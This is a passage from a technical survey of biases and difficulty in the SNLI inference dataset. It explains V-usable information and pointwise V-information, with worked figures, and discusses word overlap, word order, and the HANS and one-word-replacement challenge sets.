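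*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) found that language models write hypotheses using strategies familiar from crowd workers: generic nouns for entailment, invented relationships and intentions for neutral, and negation or incompatible activities for contradiction. BERT trained only on the crowd workers' hypotheses labeled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. The models also reused parts of the example in the instructions, as the workers had. "Couch" indicates contradiction in both SNLI and Mistral's hypotheses, and "There" indicates entailment in GPT-4's.

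The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage. SNLI's many writers had different habits and were advised not to reuse sentences. Each language model saw one premise at a time, with no record of the thousands of times it had already written about a swimming pool. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and did no filtering, and all three models date from 2023. Newer models or better prompts might do less badly.

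Training a generator on SNLI itself doesn't avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, to write new SNLI pairs, and then used Gardner and colleagues' *z* statistic to throw out pairs with strong clues. The filter removed about 85% of what GPT-2 had written.

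## Measuring difficulty in bits

The Hard subset splits SNLI's test pairs into two groups but doesn't measure differences in difficulty within either group. Researchers have usually judged a whole dataset's difficulty by comparing the best model's accuracy with people's. On SNLI, an individual annotator matches the gold label 89.0% of the time and RoBERTa 91.7%, so by this measure no difficulty is left. Yet RoBERTa gets roughly 800 of the 10,000 test pairs wrong, and comparing two averages doesn't show which pairs those are or what makes them hard. Accuracy also ignores confidence, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the model gave the right label a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

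In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) proposed measuring a dataset's difficulty for a model by how many bits of information about the labels the model can extract from the text. The fewer bits it can extract, the harder the dataset. The same unit measures the difficulty of a single pair or a group of pairs.

### Why Shannon information doesn't help

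The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another is Shannon's mutual information. If *X* is the text of a pair and *Y* its label, then

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the text. This definition assumes that the person can do unlimited computation.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encryption to show that mutual information doesn't account for limits on computation. Someone with unlimited computing time could recover the original text from the encrypted version, so both have the same mutual information with the label. Encrypting all the text in SNLI would leave its Shannon information unchanged, but BERT could do little better than guess the labels.

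Decryption wouldn't increase the Shannon information either, because no processing of the text can (this is the data processing inequality). But decrypting a text makes its label easier to predict, and much of machine learning consists of turning data into forms that make prediction easier. Xu and colleagues therefore defined information relative to an observer with limited abilities.

### Usable information

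A set of functions *V*, called a predictive family, represents the observer's abilities. Each function *f* in *V* takes a text, or an empty input written ∅, and returns a probability for every label. For BERT, *V* contains every network that one could get by changing BERT's parameters. The notation *f*[*x*](*y*) stands for the probability that *f* assigns to label *y* given text *x*.

The predictive *V*-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can reach without seeing the text:

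*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = inf E[ −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*) ]

Here E is the average over the data, and inf means the lowest value that any *f* in *V* can reach or approach. The conditional *V*-entropy is the same quantity for functions that do see the text:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = inf E[ −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) ]

The *V*-usable information is the difference between them:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

*V*-usable information is the number of bits by which the text reduces the observer's surprise at the label, where *V* is the family of models available to the observer. If *V* contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information. For an encrypted text and a realistic family of language models, it is close to zero.

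Xu and colleagues add a technical condition called optional ignorance. If one model in the family returns certain probabilities for some text, the family must also contain a model that returns those same probabilities for every text and for the empty input. A model can then always ignore the text, so access to the text can't make the family's best predictions worse, and usable information is never negative. Most neural networks meet this condition if researchers fine-tune all of their parameters.

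### One example at a time

Ethayarajh and colleagues extended the definition to single examples. Let *g* be the best member of the family for empty inputs and *g′* the best one for real inputs. The pointwise *V*-information (PVI) of a text *x* with gold label *y* is

PVI(*x* → *y*) = −log₂ *g*[∅](*y*) + log₂ *g′*[*x*](*y*).

Pointwise *V*-information (PVI) is the surprisal of the gold label without the text, minus its surprisal with the text. An example with a high PVI is easy for the model. The average PVI over a dataset is its *V*-usable information, just as the average of pointwise mutual information is Shannon's mutual information. Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information to rank words.

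Nobody can search through every possible BERT, so in practice training has to find *g* and *g′*:

1. Fine-tune the model on the training texts and their labels. The result stands in for *g′*.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy on the same labels, with every text replaced by an empty string. This copy stands in for *g*, and all it can learn is how common each label is.
3. Run both on held-out examples, which neither has trained on, and note the probability that each gives to the gold label.
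4. Compute the PVI of each example from the two probabilities, and average the results to estimate the *V*-usable information.

Some researchers don't train the second model. *The Gray Area* (2026), which studies a dataset of moderators' decisions on Reddit comments, uses the frequency of each label in the training data instead. It also divides the data into five parts and scores each part with a RoBERTa model trained on the other four, so every comment gets a PVI from a model that wasn't trained on it.

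SNLI's labels are almost equally common, so *g* gives each a probability of about 1/3, and the surprise without the text is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The PVI then depends only on the probability that *g′* gives to the gold label:

| Probability of the gold label | Surprise with the text (bits) | PVI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.585 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
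| 1/3 | 1.585 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | −1.74 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | −5.06 |

A negative PVI means that the model would have done better on the example by ignoring the text. PVI can't exceed 1.585 bits here, but it has no lower limit. Raising the gold label's probability from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.15 bits, while one confident mistake can cancel the gains from several correct predictions. The hardest example in SNLI's test set has a PVI of almost −10 bits, because the model gave its gold label a probability of about one in 3,000.

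### The half-bit threshold

BERT's predictions change from mostly right to mostly wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found roughly the same threshold on three datasets. These were SNLI, MultiNLI and CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. For balanced labels, the corresponding probability follows from

log₂ *p* = 0.5 − 1.585 = −1.085,

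which gives *p* = 0.47.

On any balanced dataset with three labels, the PVI threshold between right and wrong predictions has to fall between 0 and 0.585. A prediction is certain to be wrong if the gold label has less than a third of the probability, which corresponds to a PVI of 0, and certain to be right if it has more than half, which corresponds to 0.585. SNLI and MultiNLI therefore have similar thresholds mostly because both have three balanced labels. CoLA has two labels, so predictions switch at a probability of one half, and the PVI at that point depends on how common the gold label is. It is 0 for a label that makes up half of the data and about 0.5 for one that makes up 35%.

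On SNLI, the mean PVI of the examples that BERT gets right is 3.03 bits higher than that of the examples it gets wrong. The difference is 2.87 bits on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. If BERT is right on about 90% of SNLI examples, the two SNLI means must be near 1.5 and −1.5 bits. BERT then typically gives the gold label a probability of about 0.94 when it is right and 0.11 when it is wrong, so in most of its errors it gives the gold label a much lower probability than the label it predicts.

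### SNLI, MultiNLI and the three labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on SNLI: BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), the smallest version of GPT-2, and BART. BART extracted the most information, followed by BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and their accuracies had the same ranking.

SNLI also contains more BERT-usable information than MultiNLI. The comparison is fair because both datasets have three balanced labels and therefore the same ceiling. The result agrees with the accuracies of older models such as ESIM, and Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected it because MultiNLI covers more genres. They also found less usable information in CoLA than in either dataset, and concluded that judging grammar seems harder for BERT than inference. That conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because CoLA has only two labels and so can't contain more than 1 bit per example, which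 would leave it below SNLI even if BERT scored perfectly on it.

The next table gives the mean PVI for each label in SNLI, along with results for BERT models that saw only one of the two sentences in training and testing. The averages in the last column are close to the usable information in the whole dataset, because the labels are balanced.

| What BERT reads | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
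|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |

Given both sentences, BERT extracts about 1.19 bits of information about the label, three quarters of the maximum. The remaining 0.40 bits correspond to a typical probability of 0.76 for the gold label. Contradictions are the easiest pairs and neutral pairs the hardest. SNLI's annotators also agreed most on contradictions and least on neutral pairs.

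The hypothesis alone supplies 0.57 bits, or 48% of the total. Its share is larger when measured by accuracy. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the hypothesis alone gave BERT two thirds of its margin over the majority baseline. The shares differ because clues in the hypothesis often make the right label more likely without making it certain, and a prediction counts as correct even if the model only slightly favors the right label. A model that gave every gold label a probability of 0.5 and split the rest evenly would be 100% accurate, but it would extract only 0.585 bits.

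The premise alone is worth nothing, as one would expect when every premise comes with one hypothesis per label. But it becomes valuable once the model also has the hypothesis. The gain is the conditional *V*-information of the premise given the hypothesis:

*I*ᵥ(premise → *Y* | hypothesis) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | hypothesis) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | both) ≈ 1.19 − 0.57 = 0.62 bits

The values for the two sentences therefore don't add up to the value for the pair. Feng and colleagues' code words are the extreme case, since each word alone provides 0 bits and the two together provide the full 1.585.

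Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, used *V*-information to define ten tests of dataset features, each of which checks whether some quantity is above or below a tolerance of 0.01 bits. In one test, a feature counts as holding all of the usable information if the rest of the input, taken alone, holds none. Zhang and colleagues state that such a feature must also be sufficient, meaning that the full input adds nothing to it. SNLI is a counterexample on the BERT figures. The premise alone provides 0.00 bits, so the hypothesis passes the test, but adding the premise to the hypothesis provides another 0.62 bits.

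The differences between the labels also come almost entirely from the premise. The hypothesis-only values are nearly equal, so writers left about equally strong clues for all three labels. Adding the premise gives BERT another 0.72 bits for contradiction, 0.62 for entailment and 0.51 for neutral. Subtracting the values label by label gives only rough estimates, because each row of the table comes from a separate model trained on all three labels at once.

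Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against such subtractions for single pairs, but they do compare different pairs given the same kind of input. In one neutral pair, people watch a man interview a boy, and the hypothesis is that a group of people are sleeping on Pluto. In another, children run around a pole, and the hypothesis is that they are fighting outside. The Pluto pair is easier for BERT, probably because its hypothesis reveals more about the label.

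### Deleting one word

Retraining a model for every word in the vocabulary would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted each word from the held-out examples that contain it and measured how many bits the already trained model lost. Among contradictions, deleting "Nobody" causes an average loss of 7.3 bits, which means that the gold label's probability falls by a factor of about 150. The loss is 4.9 bits for "not" and 4.5 for "no". The largest loss for neutral examples is 4.2 bits, from deleting "tall", and for entailment it is 3.3 bits, from deleting "nap".

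Ethayarajh and colleagues call these words artifacts, and many of them match the ones that Gururangan and colleagues found by counting. But deletion is a questionable test for artifacts. Deleting "not" from "The man is not eating" reverses its meaning, so even a model that understood the sentence perfectly would lose bits. When words are ranked by the bits lost on deletion, "sleeping", "crying" and "not" are in the top ten for both entailment and contradiction. A word that was only a clue to contradiction should not be that useful for recognizing entailments. In entailment pairs, the model presumably needs the word to compare the two sentences.

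### How stable the values are

A difficulty score for one example is of little use if it changes with every training run. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI four times with different random seeds, and the PVIs from any two runs correlated at 0.877 to 0.895. The correlation between different models was above 0.80, so a pair that is hard for BERT tends to be hard for GPT-2 as well. Some of the disagreement between models may be chance, since two runs of the same model don't agree much better. On CoLA, which has less usable information, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65.

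These correlations describe the whole test set, where most examples are easy in every run. The hardest examples, which researchers often most want to find, may be less stable. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier 40 times and compared several difficulty scores, though not PVI. For most scores, hard examples varied more between runs than easy ones. Even when scores were averaged over five runs, the median example's rank could shift by 3% to 10% of the dataset if five other runs were used instead. In a test set the size of SNLI's, that would be 300 to 1,000 places. Changing the network's architecture also significantly changed the difficulty of many examples. If PVI behaves similarly, a list of SNLI's hardest pairs from one run of BERT will include some by chance.

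### Overfitting and overconfidence

The definition refers to the best model in the family, but training may not find it. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that there is no guarantee it will for large language models. If fine-tuning goes badly, the dataset will look harder than it is.

Training for too long has the same effect. In the first three passes through SNLI's training set, the estimates for the four models were similar. By the tenth pass they had fallen to their lowest values, though accuracy on the test set had barely dropped. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a model becomes less certain of the correct label long before it starts to predict a wrong one. If the gold label's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the prediction is still right, but the PVI falls from 1.43 to 0.85 bits. The ranking of examples also changes. BERT's PVIs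 after one pass have a correlation of 0.91 with its PVIs after two passes, but only 0.76 with those after ten.

The amount of training data can also limit the estimate, but for SNLI it doesn't seem to. BERT extracts about as much information after training on 80% of the data as after training on all of it.

Overconfidence also distorts the values, because PVI has no lower limit. *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023), which measures PVI for inference models that check factual claims, found that correcting for overconfidence was critical. It uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the labels by a constant *T* before converting them into probabilities. *T* comes from a separate development set. The scaling doesn't change the ranking of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

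Suppose a model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With *T* = 2, these become 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. If the first label is correct, the PVI falls only from 1.56 to 1.32 bits, but if one of the others is correct, it rises from −5.06 to −1.99. A few confident errors can therefore change the average greatly, and two studies that handle confidence differently may report different values for the same dataset.

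### Which comparisons are valid

An example's PVI depends on the distribution the example comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect "That was great!" to have a different PVI in restaurant reviews than in film reviews, even for the same model. Drawing more training examples from the same source shouldn't, in principle, change an example's PVI. Adding SNLI pairs to MultiNLI, or removing the easy ones, creates a new distribution, so the PVIs have to be computed again.

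The mean PVI of a slice, such as all entailments, also differs from the *V*-usable information of that slice, which would have to be measured by training both models on the slice alone. On a dataset that contains only entailments, a model can learn to answer "entailment" without reading the text, so the text would provide 0 bits. The mean PVI of 1.188 bits for entailment measures how easy these pairs are for a model that has to distinguish all three labels.

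Mean PVIs can be compared across labels on SNLI because the labels are balanced. When labels are unbalanced, the rarer ones can reach higher means. For a label that covers 60% of the data, even a perfect model gets only 0.74 bits per example. The fact-checking study also measured an English dataset in which evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. Refuted claims averaged 1.78 bits and supported ones 0.43, and the study concluded that refuted claims were much easier, probably because of words like "not" and "never". But a mean of 1.78 bits is possible only if the model with empty inputs gave the refuted label a probability below 0.30. Negative PVIs were also less common among the supported claims (4.5%) than among the refuted ones (10.7%), which suggests that the supported claims were not harder.

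A low PVI also does not show why an example is hard. The label may be wrong, but *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) notes that examples with very low PVI in ChaosNLI, which has many human labels per example, tend to be highly ambiguous.

### Prompted language models

Fine-tuning two copies of a model takes little compute for BERT but a lot for a model a thousand times larger. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to one unchanged model. One prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the text to label. The other has the same labels in the same order but leaves every text empty. The in-context PVI is the difference between the gold label's log-probabilities under the two prompts. Lu and colleagues numbered the labels so that each answer would be a single token, the unit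 in which a language model produces text.

They tested eight models on seven datasets, and ran the largest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on the first 500 test pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI:

| GPT-3, prompted | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Mean in-context PVI, right predictions | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Mean in-context PVI, wrong predictions | −4.77 | −3.60 |

In-context PVI separates right from wrong predictions well. GPT-3 correctly labeled 99.7% of the SNLI pairs in the top fifth by PVI and none in the bottom fifth.

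But the values aren't bits of usable information in the original sense. A mean of 2.51 is well above the ceiling of 1.585 for balanced labels, so GPT-3 typically gave these gold labels a probability below 0.18 when prompted with empty texts. It hadn't been trained to expect each label a third of the time. Lu and colleagues therefore say that only comparisons between values are meaningful.

For GPT-3, SNLI was harder than MultiNLI, the reverse of the result for BERT. Weighting the means in the table by accuracy gives an average of about 0.1 bits for SNLI and 0.9 for MultiNLI. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on only 500 pairs per dataset and an unreliable baseline, but GPT-3's accuracy was also lower on SNLI. A plausible reason is that BERT was fine-tuned on half a million pairs, from which it could learn the one-photo rule and the workers' habits, while GPT-3 saw only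 a few pairs. If so, SNLI is easy for BERT partly because the dataset's conventions are easy to learn from its training pairs.

Lu and colleagues also checked whether the choice of solved examples affects the values. The median correlation between values from different sets of examples was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3. They call the values stable, partly because the averages for different sets didn't differ significantly, but similar averages don't show that the same pairs are hard each time. The values from small models were noisier still, and Lu and colleagues recommend ordinary PVI for any model that is easy to fine-tune. For GPT-3 on SNLI, in-context PVI also tracked annotators' agreement less closely than BERT's ordinary PVI did.

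Fine-tuning has remained practical for mid-sized models. Frey and Ethayarajh fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Etsy product listings and found that listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more usable information about an AI agent's choices between products than earlier ones.

### Easy for the wrong reasons

Usable information, measured in bits, can come from shortcuts as well as from inference. For this reason, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, criticized the use of conditional *V*-information to score written explanations. They measured how much usable information an explanation adds to a yes-or-no question that takes several steps of reasoning. Their scores aren't in bits, so only their relative sizes matter here. The relevant facts, collected by people, scored 0.121. A sentence that only states the answer scored 0.673, and so did the facts with that sentence attached.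 Jiang and colleagues argue that the measure gives high scores to text that is easy to use, while a good explanation may be hard to use.

Their remedy resembles the work on hypothesis-only models. A small classifier identifies the words that leak the answer, and training then keeps the larger model from relying on them. After this correction, the facts scored 0.115 without the leaked answer and 0.119 with it, while the score for the answer alone fell to 0.038.

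The same criticism applies to SNLI. Its 1.19 bits include all the information BERT gets from the workers' habits, and stronger habits would have raised the figure. The hypotheses that GPT-4 rewrote would presumably count as a very easy dataset for BERT, which guessed 96% of their labels without a premise.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) adds a more general limitation. A trained model's average surprise reflects what the model still can't predict, not how much it had to learn. Two models can have the same average surprise on their own data but perform very differently on other tasks. *V*-usable information is a difference between two such averages, so it can't predict how well a model trained on SNLI will do on text from other sources.

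## Shared words and word order

The premise provides BERT with another 0.62 bits of information about the label beyond what the hypothesis provides, and BERT has to use the two sentences together to extract it. The crudest way to do that is to check which words the sentences share, ignoring the words' meaning and order. In SNLI, even this check is informative about the label.

### Why overlap predicts entailment

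A worker who needs a true caption can make one by deleting words from the premise. For example, deleting "in red shirts" and "on the beach" from "Two boys in red shirts are kicking a ball on the beach" leaves "Two boys are kicking a ball", which must be true of the same photo. The other two captions, one possibly true and one false, nearly always require a new word.

Gururangan and colleagues treated each sentence as an unordered collection of words and found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral hypotheses and 0.2% of contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis made entirely of premise words is entailed about 96% of the time (8.8 out of 8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2). Few clues in SNLI are as reliable, but this one covers only about 3% of the pairs.

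Partial overlap is a weaker clue that covers many more pairs. Bowman and colleagues tested a program that counts how many words must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into the other. It only had to decide whether a pair was an entailment, and it was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 66% for always answering "not entailed".

### What the shared words reveal

Ethayarajh and colleagues measured this clue in bits. They blanked out every word that occurs in only one of the two sentences and fine-tuned BERT on the result. The premise about the boys would become "Two boys ___ ___ ___ are kicking a ball ___ ___ ___", while the shortened hypothesis would have no blanks. BERT extracted 0.415 bits from this input for entailments, 0.298 for contradictions and 0.177 for neutral pairs. The average, 0.30 bits, is a quarter of what it extracts from the full text.

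Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the higher value for entailment to workers who copied from the premise. However, the blanks also show how long each sentence is, and the shared words show what the scene is about, so the amount of overlap alone is presumably somewhat less informative than these figures suggest.

The same amount of overlap can make a pair easy under one label and hard under another. When Ethayarajh and colleagues grouped the pairs by label and number of shared words, entailments that share no word with their premise had the lowest mean PVI (the bits that the text provides about one example's label), so they were the hardest. Contradictions that share no word were the easiest. Some constructed hypotheses for the beach premise suggest why:

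| Hypothesis | Label | Words shared with the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Two boys are kicking a ball. | entailment | all |
| Children play outside. | entailment | none |
| Two boys in blue shirts are kicking a ball on the beach. | contradiction | all but one |
| An old woman sleeps. | contradiction | none |

To infer "Children play outside", a model has to link boys to children, kicking a ball to playing and a beach to being outside. If it misses one of these links, the hypothesis looks like new information. "An old woman sleeps" requires much less, because under SNLI's one-photo rule a complete mismatch is good evidence for contradiction. In the pair with the blue shirts, eleven of twelve words match and the label depends on the twelfth.

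An entailment is hard when the premise and hypothesis share no words, because it requires more knowledge of word meanings and goes against a pattern that holds for most of the training data.

### Shuffling the words

Word overlap ignores word order, but this matters little for SNLI. Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence and fine-tuned a fresh BERT on the shuffled pairs. The input still separated the words of the premise from those of the hypothesis.

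| Bits extracted by BERT | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Loss | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

Shuffling the words removes about 6% of the usable information, which means that the typical probability of the gold label falls to 0.94 to 0.96 times its original value. GPT-2, DistilBERT and BART also got most of their usable information from the words without their order. This fits the results from 2015, when a network that simply added up its word representations came within 2.3 points of an LSTM.

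Because BERT was retrained on shuffled text, the experiment measures how well a model can predict the labels without word order. It doesn't show that a BERT trained on normal sentences ignores order. The order of a caption's words is also easy to guess. Given "ball", "boys" and "kicking", a reader would assume that the boys are kicking the ball, and BERT can make similar guesses because it was pretrained on a lot of text. Shuffling therefore removes information only where the same words could form two plausible sentences, or where the writer meant an implausible one.

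Every model in 2015 got the implausible sentence "A man bit a dog" wrong. They also failed on "A soup bowl prepares a woman", whose premise describes a woman preparing ingredients for soup. Bowman and colleagues explain that the subject of a caption is usually the main thing in the photo, and that workers mostly kept the same subject in their hypotheses. Models could therefore rely on the two sentences having parallel structures.

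Such pairs are rare. The clearest cases are hypotheses that use only words from the premise but don't follow from it. They make up 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs, so a test set of 10,000 pairs should contain about 13. Getting all of them wrong would lower a model's accuracy by about 0.13 percentage points. This count misses some pairs where order matters, including the dog bite example, because "bitten" and "bit" are different words. Even so, workers writing a false caption have little reason to reverse who did what, because changing one word is easier.

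The small loss from shuffling could mean that BERT is bad at using syntax or that SNLI rarely requires it. Training BERT on examples where the label depends on who did what to whom should help a lot if the data is the problem, but not much if BERT can't represent those relations.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, ran this experiment on models trained on MultiNLI, SNLI's successor. They first built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and the label depends on grammatical structure. It targets three rules of thumb that a model might have learned:

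| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from premise words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

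Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. The nouns in the core vocabulary refer to people, such as doctors, judges and actors. Any of them could plausibly pay, see or advise any other, so general knowledge can't replace word order as it can in captions. Every verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction in which HANS uses it.

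HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but does not rule it out.

McCoy and colleagues expected models to adopt the heuristics because the training data supports them. They counted 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs in which the lexical overlap heuristic is right and 261 in which it is wrong. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these pairs with a separate rule about negation.

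"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models on HANS: DAM, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which builds up each sentence from its grammatical structure; and BERT. Guessing would be right half of the time.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
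| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time, so BERT's perfect score on pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" doesn't show that it understood the passive. BERT was never right when the hypothesis was false because it kept the original order of the nouns. It also scored 0% when the subject and object changed places.

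HANS is harder for people than MultiNLI, partly because some of its sentences are easy to misread. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 crowd workers for failing control questions. The remaining workers were right 76% of the time, and three linguists were right 97% of the time. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics don't explain their mistakes.

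McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score didn't fall. ESIM did about as well. DAM reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, as one would expect of a model that doesn't use word order. BERT and ESIM could evidently represent the structures they needed, but MultiNLI had provided too little training signal for them to learn to use those structures.

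To check whether the models had just memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added training data and tested on those. They found that BERT had learned more than the templates, but much less than a general rule about English syntax. The added pairs raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses from 18% to 84%, but lowered its accuracy on entailed passives from 100% to 0%, probably because the only passives left in the added data were non-entailed. On a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the added pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

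So the training data explains most of the failure, and BERT's limited ability to generalize explains some of it. Training on SNLI probably rewards learning syntax even less than training on MultiNLI does. Gururangan and colleagues' percentages imply that SNLI has roughly 16,700 entailed hypotheses made only of premise words and about 760 that are not entailed, a ratio of 22 to 1. The ratio in McCoy and colleagues' count for MultiNLI is 8 to 1, although the two counts may not have used the same method.

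### Replacing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short noun phrase in a premise from SNLI's training set. This keeps the sentence structure, whereas HANS keeps the words and changes the structure. In one example, the premise has a man holding a saxophone and the hypothesis has him holding an electric guitar, which is a contradiction under the one-photo rule. In another, a girl who is "very sad" becomes "very unhappy", which is an entailment.

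All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training set, so no model could fail because a word was new to it. Three crowd workers checked each pair by answering whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information and whether it is ungrammatical. The final set has 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI by the same method, so the new pairs are easier for people. For models trained on SNLI they were much harder:

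| Model | SNLI test set | One-word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |

KIM is a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, such as synonyms and opposites. Adding WordNet to ESIM raises accuracy by less than a point on SNLI and by 18 points on the replacements, so models need little of this knowledge for SNLI's own test set. A simple rule that looks up the changed words in WordNet scored 85.8% on the replacements. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports scores of 65.1% and 65.6% for two more networks trained on SNLI.

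Because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every model in the table, and Glockner and colleagues warn against using the set on its own. The low scores do show that the models often didn't answer "contradiction" when two sentences were nearly identical. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, compared with 70.5% for the WordNet rule. Glockner and colleagues suspect that overlap explains ESIM's score, since a model that treats nearly identical sentences as entailments will get synonyms right without having learned any.

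ESIM could learn that two words exclude each other, but only from examples. Its accuracy on a contradiction depended on how many training contradictions had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis:

| Such training examples | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

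Colors are common in photo captions, and ESIM got 96.1% of the color replacements right, compared with 25.4% for countries and 3.3% for planets. Models of this generation represent each word as a list of numbers learned from ordinary text. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so the lists for "Mexico" and "Peru" are almost alike. DAM, which doesn't adjust these lists during training, was right on 46.2% of the contradictions whose two words had moderately similar lists, but on only 20.2% of those whose words had the most similar lists.

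### When few words match

HANS and the one-word replacements both test pairs with high overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the whole range of overlap. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, tested them on all of SNLI and grouped the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment.

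| Hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Some, under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
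| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

With low overlap, the models tend to miss entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias and note that it affects a much wider range of pairs than the bias toward entailment, which appears only when every word matches. When just one word is unmatched, RoBERTa recognizes 92.7% of the non-entailed pairs. This suggests that pretrained models handle one-word changes better than the models of 2018, though the two groups were tested on different pairs.

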